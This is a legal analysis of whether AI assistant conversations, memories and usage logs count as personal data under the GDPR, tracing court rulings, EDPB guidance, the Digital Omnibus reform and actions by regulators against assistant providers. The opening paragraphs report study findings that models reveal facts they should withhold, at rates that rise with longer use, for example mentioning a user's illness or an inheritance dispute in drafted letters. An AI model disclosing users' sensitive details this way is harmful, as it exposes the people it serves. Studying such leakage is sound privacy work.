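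The models' violation rates reached 69%. After one task, GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, had revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld, but this rose to 9.6% after 40. Running each prompt five times raised the figure to 25.1%, because the model revealed different facts on different attempts. A single test can therefore make a model look safer than it is in long use. *Privacy Collapse* reports that further training for helpfulness can make models worse at judging what to share, and gives the example of a model that mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

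*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use the CIMemories benchmark for its main experiments, because many of the benchmark's memories make sense only together and the published version is missing a large part of the labels. This makes the exact rates hard to reproduce.

Such a mistake could reveal the hydrologist's illness to someone who already knows who she is, so the question of identification would not arise. For example, the assistant might mention her illness in a letter it drafts to her landlord about damp, and she might send it without noticing.

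### When the stricter rules apply

Article 9 bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. The same rule covers data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation.

The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that data can fall under Article 9 because of what can be inferred from it. *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required some people to declare their partner's name for publication online. The Court held that the name could reveal the person's sexual orientation by deduction, so Article 9 applied. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the medicine might have been for someone else. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*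 (2023), it held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

The table applies these rulings to what an assistant's provider might hold.

| What the provider holds | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|
| A memory that the hydrologist has her illness | Yes, this is health data |
| A false memory that she has multiple sclerosis | Yes, since the information need not be correct |
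| Her question about the dose of her medicine | Probably, by comparison with the pharmacy orders |
| A memory that a male user's husband is called Thomas | Yes, because it reveals his sexual orientation |
| One question about a church's opening hours | Probably not by itself |

The rules are uncertain for the last row. Models can infer so much that almost every long chat history would fall under Article 9 if it covered any data that allows a guess about religion or health. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on social media advertising take a narrower view. One visit to a place that believers often go to would not generally be enough, but placing the visitor in a religious category would be, even if the category was wrong. A provider that lets its software write "User is Catholic" has placed the user in such a category. If it stores only the question about opening hours, it has a better argument that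 Article 9 does not apply, though that argument gets weaker as similar questions accumulate in the same record.

Providers handle sensitive information in memory differently. By default, Claude does not save health, beliefs, politics and similar topics. Users can switch this on, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves such information, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Even then, Claude does not save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status to memory. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if users share it. Neither approach affects whether the conversations themselves are personal data, since they still contain whatever the user typed.

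One sensitive entry can also change the rules for the rest of a file. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court considered datasets that mix ordinary and sensitive data. The EDPB reads the ruling to mean that the stricter rules cover the whole set whenever the company cannot process the parts separately. If a provider feeds the hydrologist's entire memory summary, including the line about her illness, into every conversation, it would need an Article 9 exception even when she only wants a recipe.

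## For whom the data is personal: providers, contractors, courts and researchers

The provider must follow the stricter rules on health data because the hydrologist's memory file is personal data when the provider holds it. Those rules might not apply to another company that received the same file without her name. That depends on whose knowledge a court considers when deciding whether someone can identify her.

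European lawyers have long disagreed about this. On the absolute view, data is personal for everyone as long as anyone can identify the person. While the provider keeps the table connecting "user 48213" to the hydrologist, her coded conversations would be personal data even for a stranger who will never see the table. On the relative view, the same conversations can be personal data for the provider and anonymous for the stranger, because they have different means of identifying her. The Court of Justice has moved towards the relative view in two judgments nine years apart, but with conditions that many chat logs would not meet.

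### *Breyer* and the IP addresses

Patrick Breyer, a German politician and privacy campaigner, sued the state because many federal websites recorded their visitors' IP addresses and the times of their visits. The state wanted the records to fend off attacks and prosecute attackers. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that a visitor's internet provider assigned a new one for each connection. The state could see which address had opened a page and when, but only the internet provider knew which customer had been using that address.

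In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that one party does not have to hold all the information needed to identify a person. It asked whether the German state, which ran the websites, had a reasonably likely way to combine its records with the internet provider's. German law generally barred the provider from giving a customer's name directly to a website operator, but after an attack the operator could go to the authorities, who could obtain the name. The Court held that a dynamic IP address is personal data for an operator that has such a legal route. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling in 2017 and classified the addresses as personal data.

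The judgment gives some support to both views. The Court took the relative approach by looking at what this particular operator could do. But it accepted a rather remote possibility of identification, since the operator would need an attack, a complaint and help from the authorities to learn a single name, and most visitors never carry out an attack. The EDPB draws a firm rule from the case that if the law gives a party access to the missing information, that access is a means reasonably likely to be used. This rule makes little difference to the hydrologist's provider, which already has her name, but matters more for a company that receives only her IP address and the times of her sessions.

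### *EDPS v SRB* and the coded comments

The shareholders' comments in *EDPS v SRB* related to their authors because they expressed opinions. It was harder to decide whether anyone outside the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, could identify those authors.

The SRB had taken control of Banco Popular in 2017 and sold it. It then had to decide whether the former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation, and it invited their comments. They registered with proof of who they were and what they had owned, then filled in a form. The SRB gave each comment a random code, sorted the comments by topic, and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation for the SRB. Deloitte received the codes but had no access to the register of names.

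The SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. Five people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions, and the EDPS found that the SRB should have told them. The EU's General Court overturned this finding in 2023 because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify the authors. The EDPS appealed.

On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data is personal for everyone merely because somebody holds the key. The data may be anonymous for a recipient that cannot reverse the coding and has no other realistic way to identify people, such as comparing the data with other sources. Recipients of coded conversations will often have another way to identify people, because conversations contain far more personal detail than the comments in that case, which were about the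 valuation of a bank.

The SRB lost on the duty to inform. The Court reasoned that this duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and that it concerns the relationship between the organisation and the person. The comments were personal data for the SRB at that moment, so it had to tell each person who would receive the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone from them. Otherwise people would have to decide whether to comment without knowing where their comments would go.

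In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the 2023 judgment and sent the case back to the General Court, according to the official notice. It did not find that the comments were anonymous for Deloitte, although companies often cite the 2025 judgment as proof that coded data is anonymous for anyone without the key. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

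### When the recipient's own means do not decide

The EDPB's draft guidelines begin with the question of who the data is meant to be anonymous for. The Board normally assesses anonymity for each party by that party's own means of identifying people, but it limits this approach in ways that matter for assistants.

Under paragraph 15, data is personal for a processor if it is personal for the controller it works for. In the draft's example, an online shop sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The shop can identify the customers, so the data is personal for the agency too, even if the agency could never work out any of their names. Without this rule, a company could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing its work to someone who knows less. But suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to a research institute that decides for itself what to do with them and will never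 return them. The institute does not work for the hospital, so whether the data is personal for the institute depends on whether it has the means to identify the patients itself.

Passing data on can make it personal again. Suppose the institute holds the hydrologist's coded conversations and cannot identify her, but is likely to share them with the water authority where she works. Under paragraph 21, if one cannot rule out that the authority has realistic means of identifying her, the data is personal for the transfer and for whatever the authority does with it afterwards. It also becomes personal for the institute. The Board bases this on *EDPS v SRB* and on an earlier case about the truck maker Scania, which had to give independent repairers access to vehicle identification numbers. The Court held that such a number becomes personal data for a repairer once the repairer can connect it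 to an owner, and indirectly for the manufacturer that supplies it.

The "cannot rule out" test is easy to meet. A company that gives data to one known recipient under close supervision might be able to rule out identification, but a company that publishes the data seldom could.

A ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change the contract or ignore it (paragraph 34). Even when the contract only supports technical protection, its terms should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable.

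Even a genuine legal ban may not be enough to make data anonymous. In one of the draft's examples, a media company gives coded data to a public authority and keeps the original sources on servers with outdated security. The authority obeys the law and will not break into those servers, so the data is anonymous for it. Foreign hackers, however, might intercept the shared data and break into the servers, and several media companies have already had such break-ins. The data is not anonymous for the hackers, and the company decides to improve its security before it tests the data again. By the same reasoning, an assistant provider's security can affect whether the logs it shares are anonymous.

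### A cloud company that stores the logs

Suppose the hydrologist's provider rents servers from a cloud company and stores its users' conversations there in encrypted form. Under paragraph 15, the logs are personal data for the cloud company as well, because it stores them on the provider's behalf. This is so even though the company does not have the key and, judged by its own means, would hold meaningless data.

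A contractor that acts as a processor needs a contract with the provider that sets out what it may do. It must also keep the logs secure, tell the provider about any breach, and follow the rules on sending personal data outside the EU. These duties make sense even if the contractor cannot read the logs, because it could still lose them or let someone copy them.

If the cloud company started using the logs for its own products, it would be deciding the purpose, so under the GDPR it would be a controller for that use. Whether the logs were personal data for the company would then depend on its own means of identifying people. It would need readable text to do anything useful, and that text would probably identify some of the users, which would make it personal data.

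### The contractors of Project Lily

Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media into an OpenAI programme known internally as Project Lily. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. They do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first removes personal information with a model called Privacy Filter, which OpenAI says can miss unusual identifiers.

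A contractor could find out considerably more with the summary. A request to improve a paragraph about flood defences might come from any of thousands of people, but if the summary shows that the user is a hydrologist in a certain region who is preparing for a custody hearing, the request might fit only one person.

In law, however, it probably does not matter whether the contractors can recognise her. They rate replies for OpenAI under its instructions, and OpenAI can connect the conversation to her account. If they act on OpenAI's behalf, as seems likely from the description, the conversation is personal data in their hands even if none of them could guess who wrote it. Their location does not change this, although OpenAI may need additional safeguards if it sends Europeans' conversations to contractors abroad.

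404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer at first, but pointed to a help page after the report came out. Constantin argues that, under the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, OpenAI had to tell users this when it collected their conversations.

She is right that OpenAI cannot excuse its silence by pointing out that the contractors see no names. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the rule, because the GDPR requires a company to state either the recipients of personal data or their categories, and a privacy policy that mentions service providers may be enough. The judgment was about naming a recipient, not warning people that a human might read what they wrote. A user could still argue that the GDPR's general duty of transparency requires such a warning, since few people would guess from "service providers" that a stranger is reading their questions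 about an illness.

Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic told 404 Media that its reviewers see conversations from users who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Removing them protects users, but under the processor rule the conversations are still personal data for the reviewers.

### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI in a federal court in Manhattan over the use of their articles. They asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to see how often the assistant reproduced their work, and to answer OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated ChatGPT into doing so. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million conversations from consumer accounts, dating from December 2022 to November 2024, and began removing identifying details. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand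 over only the conversations connected with the publishers' articles.

On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the entire sample once it had finished removing those details. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that the people who wrote them had no part in the dispute. It also argued that a complete conversation reveals much more than a single question and answer, just as overhearing a whole conversation reveals more than overhearing a few seconds of it.

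Wang refused in early December. She reasoned that conversations that do not reproduce any article could still be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people do with ChatGPT. She accepted that users' privacy was a sincere concern, but treated it as one factor among several, which could not prevail when the logs were clearly relevant and easy to produce. She also pointed to three protections: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the material and how they could use it.

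District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court restricted the disclosure of wiretapped phone calls. Stein found the comparison weak, because the people on those calls did not know that anyone was recording them, while ChatGPT's users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI. He also found no rule that a court must choose the least intrusive way of obtaining evidence. His ruling settled what OpenAI had to hand over and left the copyright claims open. (An earlier order in the same litigation, to preserve chats that users had deleted, raised a separate problem.)

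American rulings on whether a company must produce chat logs don't decide whether the logs are personal data in the EU. American judges ask whether evidence is relevant and whether the burden of producing it is proportionate. They can order a company to hand over material that identifies people, and restrict access to protect those people. Under the GDPR, the first question is whether the logs are personal data, and it would have to be answered separately for each side in the case.

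The sample is still personal data for OpenAI as long as the company keeps the original conversations, because it can search them for a sentence from the sample and find the account. OpenAI would therefore need a legal basis to disclose the conversations of anyone the GDPR protects. A foreign court order does not automatically provide one. Under Article 48, such orders are recognised only if they are based on an international agreement, although a company may have other grounds for the transfer.

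The publishers do not work for OpenAI, so whether the data is personal for them depends on their own means of identifying users. They have no access to the accounts, and a protective order is much stronger than a contractual promise because a judge can punish anyone who breaks it. Their lawyers and experts would risk their careers by searching for a user. These are good reasons to think the publishers are unlikely to try to identify anyone.

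It does not help with conversations that identify someone as soon as a person reads them. Under paragraph 27 of the EDPB's draft, the likely means of identification matter only for people who have not yet been identified. If the hydrologist's letter to her lawyer still has her name at the top, the publishers' expert can identify her just by reading it. If the sample contained disclosures at the 8% rate that Mollaeefar and colleagues found in publicly shared chats using a model, a filter that caught 99% of them would have missed about 16,000. Private chats may differ from shared ones, but a handful of signed letters would be enough to make the whole sample personal data for the publishers.

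Random sampling gives users some protection. If the sample contains one in every 1,000 conversations and the hydrologist had 300 conversations in those two years, the chance that at least one of hers is included is about 26%, and the chance of two or more is under 4%. Unlike someone who held her complete history, the publishers would seldom have several conversations by the same person to piece together.

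### A researcher who downloads a public dataset

A researcher who downloads a collection of chats from the internet decides alone what to do with it, so the researcher's own means of identifying people count. These now include an AI agent that can search for a person for a few dollars, as other researchers showed with Anthropic's published interviews. If the collection contains conversations as detailed as those interviews, it is probably personal data for the researcher, who then becomes a controller, perhaps without realizing it.

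Two provisions limit the consequences for researchers. Article 14 exempts them from informing each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Under Article 11, a controller that can show it cannot identify someone does not have to answer that person's request for a copy of their data, unless the person supplies details that make identification possible. The researcher would still have to keep the data secure and would need a legal basis, plus an Article 9 exception if the chats reveal illnesses or beliefs.

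The organisation that publishes the collection has a harder task, because it must consider everyone who might download it. *OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release in which the EU's anti-fraud office described a Greek scientist without naming her, and a journalist worked out who she was. The EDPB takes from the judgment that investigative journalists' abilities count, because they are among the intended readers of a press release and have better research skills than most people. By the same reasoning, the publisher of a public chat dataset would have to consider the abilities of skilled data analysts, for whom the dataset is meant.

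Publishers of such datasets often add a licence under which users promise not to identify anyone. This gives little protection, because the publisher often does not know who has downloaded the file and cannot check what they do with it. A licence would protect people better if researchers had to apply by name and work on the publisher's own computers.

### Legal clarity or a loophole

Supporters of the relative view argue that the absolute view makes almost everything personal data and so wastes effort. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank backed by a law firm and its member companies, recommends writing the relative view into Article 4(1). Its *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) argues that an overly broad definition takes limited resources away from the risks that matter to people. An article in the National Law Review argues that a sender still needs a legal basis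 to share data, but that the transfer should be viewed more favourably if the recipient could identify people only in theory. Another argument is that recipients have less reason to ask for coded data instead of names if both bring the same duties.

Opponents fear that companies would make sure that whoever uses the data never holds the key. When the European Commission proposed to write the relative view into the GDPR, noyb, the Vienna privacy organisation led by Max Schrems, objected that whether the law applied would then depend on what each company said it could do. If a recipient tells the hydrologist that it cannot identify her and therefore holds no personal data about her, she cannot check, because she has no right to see the file that might prove otherwise.

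The Court's conditions partly address this. A company cannot avoid data protection rules by hiring a contractor, because whether the data is personal is still judged from the company's position, and it cannot hide from its users who receives their data. It is still hard to check whether a recipient can identify people from the data, and an authority would have to investigate.

Someone who has a year of the hydrologist's chats can probably identify her from the text, so full conversation histories would be personal data on either view. The choice between the two views matters much more for thin records, such as a code with a list of session times, which only the provider or a tracking company could connect to her.

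### The Digital Omnibus

Under the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, part of the Digital Omnibus, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Nor would it become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This second point is hard to reconcile with the rule that the EDPB takes from *EDPS v SRB* and the Scania case, that data which is not personal for its holder becomes personal when the holder passes it to someone who can identify people.

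The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the change in a joint opinion on 11 February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they considered it narrower than the case law and warned that it might encourage companies to look for loopholes. They also opposed a plan to let the Commission decide in a later legal act when coded data stops being personal. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, they argued that this would affect the scope of data protection law.

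In the Council, the member states had already begun to move away from the Commission's text. The table shows how the wording changed across their drafts. It draws on reporting by the IAPP, on Tar (2026), *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, and on the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft that later versions replaced.

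| Text | Definition of personal data | Coded data |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Adds the relative view | Lets the Commission set criteria for when it stops being personal |
| Council, February 2026 | Drops the addition | Drops the Commission's new power |
| Council, June 2026 | Keeps the present wording | Has a new Article 29a on pseudonymisation, with a paragraph on passing data to someone who can identify people |
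| Council, 3 September 2026 | Keeps the present wording | States that it is not personal for an organisation unable to identify the person |

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the Council's early changes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March, Austria was pleased to keep the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing a new one. Barczentewicz (2026), a supporter of reform, complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was cutting the binding text and leaving more to the regulators, whose broad readings had, in his view, made reform necessary.

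Ambassadors failed to agree on a position on 7 October but reached one on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Journalists describe the outcome differently. White reports that the Council kept the existing definition, Rudl that it left the definition unchanged on the surface, and Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, that it adopted a relative definition supported by a new article on pseudonymisation. These accounts are compatible if the agreed text still works like the September draft, because Article 4(1) would then stay as it is and the new article would apply the relative view to coded data.

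That would bring the GDPR closer to *EDPS v SRB* than the Commission's proposal would, but much would depend on how the article deals with later recipients. A provider that sent coded chats to an independent laboratory could cite the article to argue that the chats were anonymous for the laboratory. The provider would still have to show that nobody there could identify the hydrologist from what she wrote.

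Another part of the Council's position could make the classification less important for training AI. Under the agreed text, companies could rely on a legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, though Rudl notes that people would keep a right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the provision a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would allow almost any use connected with AI, including the use of old chats. noyb opposes the provision, and the text may still change. If noyb's reading is right, a provider would have less reason to argue that its training data is anonymous, because it could use the data anyway.

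Parliament has not yet adopted a position. *EU’s draft digital rules on personal data create uncertainty, lawmaker says* (Newman, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, a leading member on the file, said in March that the Commission's relative definition would create more legal uncertainty, while business groups welcomed the definition. The civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in late June. It largely keeps the safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since had more than 1,000 amendments to consider, by Rijo's count.

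Negotiations with the Council can start only once Parliament has agreed its own text, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The EU's heads of government had asked for a deal by the end of 2026.

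## How regulators treat behavioural data

A code with a list of session times contains no name and no text that reveals one, so whether it is personal data depends on what a regulator means by identifying someone. European authorities have worked this out mainly in disputes about online advertising, where companies have long recorded what visitors do without knowing their names. They have had few occasions to apply their answer to AI assistants.

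Their texts also differ in legal weight. A judgment of the Court of Justice binds courts and authorities throughout the EU, whereas guidelines do not bind the courts. A decision against one company binds only that company, and a court can annul it.

### The IAB Europe ruling on consent choices

Suppose the hydrologist opens a news website and a banner asks which companies may track her. The site's consent software encodes her answer as a string of characters, called a TC String, and shares it with advertising platforms. It also places a cookie on her device. Companies bidding to show her an advertisement can then see what she has agreed to. IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising, wrote the rules for this system.

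The string reveals very little about her. If she clicks "accept all", her choices are identical to those of millions of other people. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority nevertheless decided that the string was personal data, and fined IAB Europe €250,000 for several breaches of the GDPR. IAB Europe appealed, and the appeal court in Brussels asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the definition of personal data.

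The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2024) ruled that the string is personal data if someone can use reasonable means to connect it with an identifier, such as the device's IP address, and so identify the user. The Court held that this applies even though IAB Europe could not make that connection without help from others.

IAB Europe reads the judgment more narrowly. It says the string is personal data in its hands only if it has reasonable means of identifying a person from it. The Court had assumed that IAB Europe could require its members to hand over the missing information, but IAB Europe says that assumption was the Belgian authority's error. The Court sent the point back to the judges in Brussels to check.

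The Belgian Market Court ruled against IAB Europe on 14 May 2025. According to the Belgian DPA's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court annulled the DPA's decision on procedural grounds but agreed with its reasoning, confirmed the fine, and held that the TC String is personal data. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for what happens inside the auctions. DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025) adds that the judgment covers only versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the system, which the industry had already replaced.

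An assistant's provider holds many records of this kind, for example that the hydrologist has switched off training or clicked thumbs-down on one answer. Many other users have done the same, but each fact becomes information about her when the provider stores it next to her IP address or account code.

### Recognising a device without knowing its owner

In the consent case, the string was linked to an IP address. The EDPB goes further in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, saying that a company can identify someone without one. According to paragraph 25, a website can use a browser fingerprint to recognise a visitor from page to page and on later visits.

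Example 6 of the draft applies this to the advertising company described earlier, which tracks visitors across several websites using codes made from their fingerprints. Both the code and the raw fingerprint identify the visitor for the websites and for the advertising company, even though the company never deals with the visitor directly.

In the EDPB's view, identifying people means telling them apart in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, with or without a name.

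The GDPR's text gives some support to the view that singling someone out counts as identifying them, but does not settle the matter. Recital 26 mentions "singling out" as an example of a means of identifying a person. The EDPB in effect treats singling out as identification if it allows the person to be treated differently. A critic can reply that a means of identifying someone is not the same as having identified them. In *Breyer* the IP address could lead to a name, and in the IAB Europe case the consent string could lead to an IP address. The Court of Justice did not have to decide in either case whether data is personal when a company can recognise a browser but has no means of learning more.

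### If telling people apart is enough

The main objection to the principle is that it makes almost all behavioural data personal. The studies of uniqueness found that nearly everyone's browsing, purchases or session times differ from everyone else's. If being different is enough to make data personal, the exception for anonymous data would cover hardly any detailed records.

PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, describes the draft's example of a cinema survey with thirty questions that people answer in their own words. Almost every set of answers is therefore unique, but the cinema may still treat the data as anonymous because nothing in the answers shows who gave them.

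The fingerprint differs from the survey because its pattern recurs. A device shows the same settings on its next visit, so the company can connect it with the old record and act on it. A person who filled in a survey about popcorn and seats leaves no such trace anywhere else. Another of the draft's examples lies in between. A board game shop removes the direct identifiers from its purchase records, but some of its customers list the games they own on a public website. If the shop's records match those lists, they fail the linkage test, even though they contain no names or email addresses.

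The hydrologist's session times can fall on either side of this line. They are like the fingerprint while a code still connects them and the assistant recognises her on her next visit. A two-year-old file of session lengths, with no codes, dates or addresses, is much closer to the survey if it is all an engineer has.

The objection is therefore largely right about running services. A provider that remembers its users between sessions can nearly always treat them differently, so under the draft nearly all its behavioural records are personal data. The definition is very wide because these services keep recognising people. The objection is weaker for old records that nobody can connect with a returning user or another source. It remains uncertain how a court would draw the line.

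### Avast's browsing histories

One European enforcement case concerned records of behaviour without names. Avast, an antivirus software maker, collected its users' browsing histories and passed them to its subsidiary Jumpshot, which sold them to other companies. Avast told users it had anonymised the data. The Czech data protection authority found that the histories, each tied to a unique identifier, were still personal data because someone could re-identify at least some users. In 2024 it fined Avast 351 million crowns, about €14 million.

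This is stronger evidence than the advertising example of how regulators enforce the law, because the company had relied on anonymity and lost. But a browsing history contains more clues to someone's identity than a list of session times, because some web addresses include an account name or member number. Similarly, a link to a conversation can lead to the whole conversation.

### What the ChatGPT taskforce assumed

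When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had no office in the EU, so no single authority was in charge and several began their own investigations. The EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them. Its report of 23 May 2024 offers preliminary views, not formal guidance, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*.

The taskforce's report divides OpenAI's use of data into stages, listed in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. The earlier stages cover the text gathered for training, mostly from the web, and the later ones cover users' prompts, ChatGPT's answers, and the use of prompts for further training. The taskforce counted uploaded files and users' ratings of the answers as part of the prompts, so it covered a little usage data as well as text.

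According to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*, OpenAI relied on its legitimate interests to use ChatGPT conversations. A company needs such a legal basis only for personal data, so OpenAI was not arguing that the conversations were anonymous. The taskforce could therefore consider OpenAI's duties without first deciding whether the conversations were personal data. It said that OpenAI must tell users if it trains on personal data in their prompts, cannot use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for what they type, and must prove that its safeguards work.

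All of this assumes that conversations contain personal data. OpenAI's clearly did, so the taskforce did not need to ask whether session times would still count as personal data if OpenAI kept them after deleting the accounts.

### Italy's decision against OpenAI

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, went further than the taskforce. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy, after a software bug had shown ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It conditionally lifted the restriction in April but continued to investigate, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign.

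Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) examined OpenAI's privacy policy as it stood in March 2023. The policy distinguished data that users supplied, such as account details and the content of chats, from data that the service collected automatically, including log data, usage data, device information, cookies and analytics. The Garante treated all of these as personal data, and its record of OpenAI's defence contains no objection to this.

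OpenAI's privacy policy gave one list of purposes for every kind of data. The Garante objected that a company should say which data serves which purpose, since it needs only some of its data to send messages to users, for example. Users could not have learned from the policy what OpenAI did with their session times. Nor would they have understood that their chats helped to train the model, because the policy listed only research and providing and improving the services.

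The Garante's exchange with OpenAI over the word "de-identified" bears most on nameless records. OpenAI's policy grouped anonymous and de-identified information together as data that OpenAI could no longer associate with the user. The Garante said this was wrong because de-identification is reversible, while anonymous information cannot be traced back to a person. OpenAI replied that the legal threshold for anonymity is high, and that by "de-identified" it had meant information that was not fully anonymous and was therefore still personal data.

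OpenAI conceded the point the one time an authority pressed it. The concession is more useful than the Garante's definition of anonymity, which requires complete irreversibility and is stricter than the Court of Justice's test, under which the likelihood of identification need only be insignificant. The concession does not bind other providers or establish whether a particular OpenAI file would be anonymous today.

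The bug let some users see strangers' chat titles, such as "Medication and custody hearing", which recorded behaviour without a name. OpenAI's list of the personal data involved included names, email addresses and parts of payment card details, but not the titles. The titles were surely personal data for OpenAI, since it knew whose they were. For a user who saw a stranger's title, that would depend on whether the title was enough to recognise the person.

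### The fine's fate on appeal

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of challenge, that the Garante was the wrong authority.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company based in one EU country answers to that country's authority for processing that affects several countries. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for this purpose on 15 February 2024. The Garante had lawfully opened its case by then but had not decided it, so the court held that it should have sent the whole file to the Irish authority. The Garante had sent only the part about continuing violations, arguing that it could still punish completed ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction and noted that an authority would have to examine the violations before it could know whether it was competent to examine them.

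The court did not examine the other nine grounds, so it neither approved nor rejected what the Garante had written about logs, legal bases or de-identified data. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, but the judgment's reasoning is only about competence. The article also describes the fine as the only one of its kind in Europe, but in 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because its privacy policy did not give a clear legal basis for using people's data. In that case too, the Garante assumed that the users' data was personal.

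### Other authorities and assistants

Two authorities acted against DeepSeek, the Chinese assistant, in early 2025. One was Italy's Garante, which restricted how the two companies that run the service could use Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026). The companies had argued on territorial grounds that European law did not apply to them, and they did not dispute that the data was personal.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, along with information about their devices, networks and apps, to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. In April 2025 it recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts destroyed. The device and network details are usage data, but the Commission objected to their transfer without a proper legal basis, so it did not have to decide whether they would be personal information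 by themselves.

An earlier Korean case came closer. Scatter Lab trained its chatbot Lee Luda on people's private KakaoTalk messages and published a sample online with identifying details partly removed. In 2021 the Commission fined the company and found that the published messages still contained information that could identify people, such as first names, places and relationships. Its decision concerned the content of conversations, not the times or patterns of use.

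In Denmark, the concern is what employees paste into assistants. The Danish data protection authority received at least 77 reports of personal data shared with AI services between early 2024 and October 2026, 49 of them in 2026, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). The reports involved names, national identity numbers and health information. In one case, an employee of an after-school club gave ChatGPT photographs of the children to turn into funny football pictures. All of this was clearly personal data. The increase in reports may reflect wider use of AI or greater readiness to report mistakes, not only more carelessness.

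The Danish authority found that internal rules were often not enough, and suggested that employers log how their staff use AI and carry out spot checks. Such a log would itself be behavioural data. If the water authority kept one, it would show when the hydrologist used an assistant and perhaps what she asked. The log would be personal data for her employer, because the employer knows who uses which laptop.

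The British, French and Irish authorities have dealt with neighbouring questions:

- **United Kingdom.** The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined Snap's chatbot My AI and closed the case in 2024, after Snap had improved its assessment of the risks to users, including children. It treated the chats as personal data throughout. Its guidance on anonymisation from March 2025 asks whether a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person without special skills who wants to find someone, could do so. In January 2026 it published a report on AI agents, which warns that they may gather more personal data than a task requires. That report looks ahead to possible problems and does not set out rules.
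- **France.** The CNIL completed a series of recommendations on developing AI in July 2025. They deal with training data and with when a trained model itself falls under the GDPR, so they affect logs mainly when a provider trains on them.
- **Ireland.** The Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in April 2025 into how X trained its Grok models on users' public posts. Its subject is those posts, not what people type to Grok in private. The Irish authority is also the one to which the Rome court said the ChatGPT case belonged.

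In these proceedings, no authority decided whether an assistant's usage data remains personal after the name is removed. The authorities have mostly dealt with account data or text that named people, which was obviously personal. Providers still have to classify nameless usage data by analogy with advertising.

### California's definition

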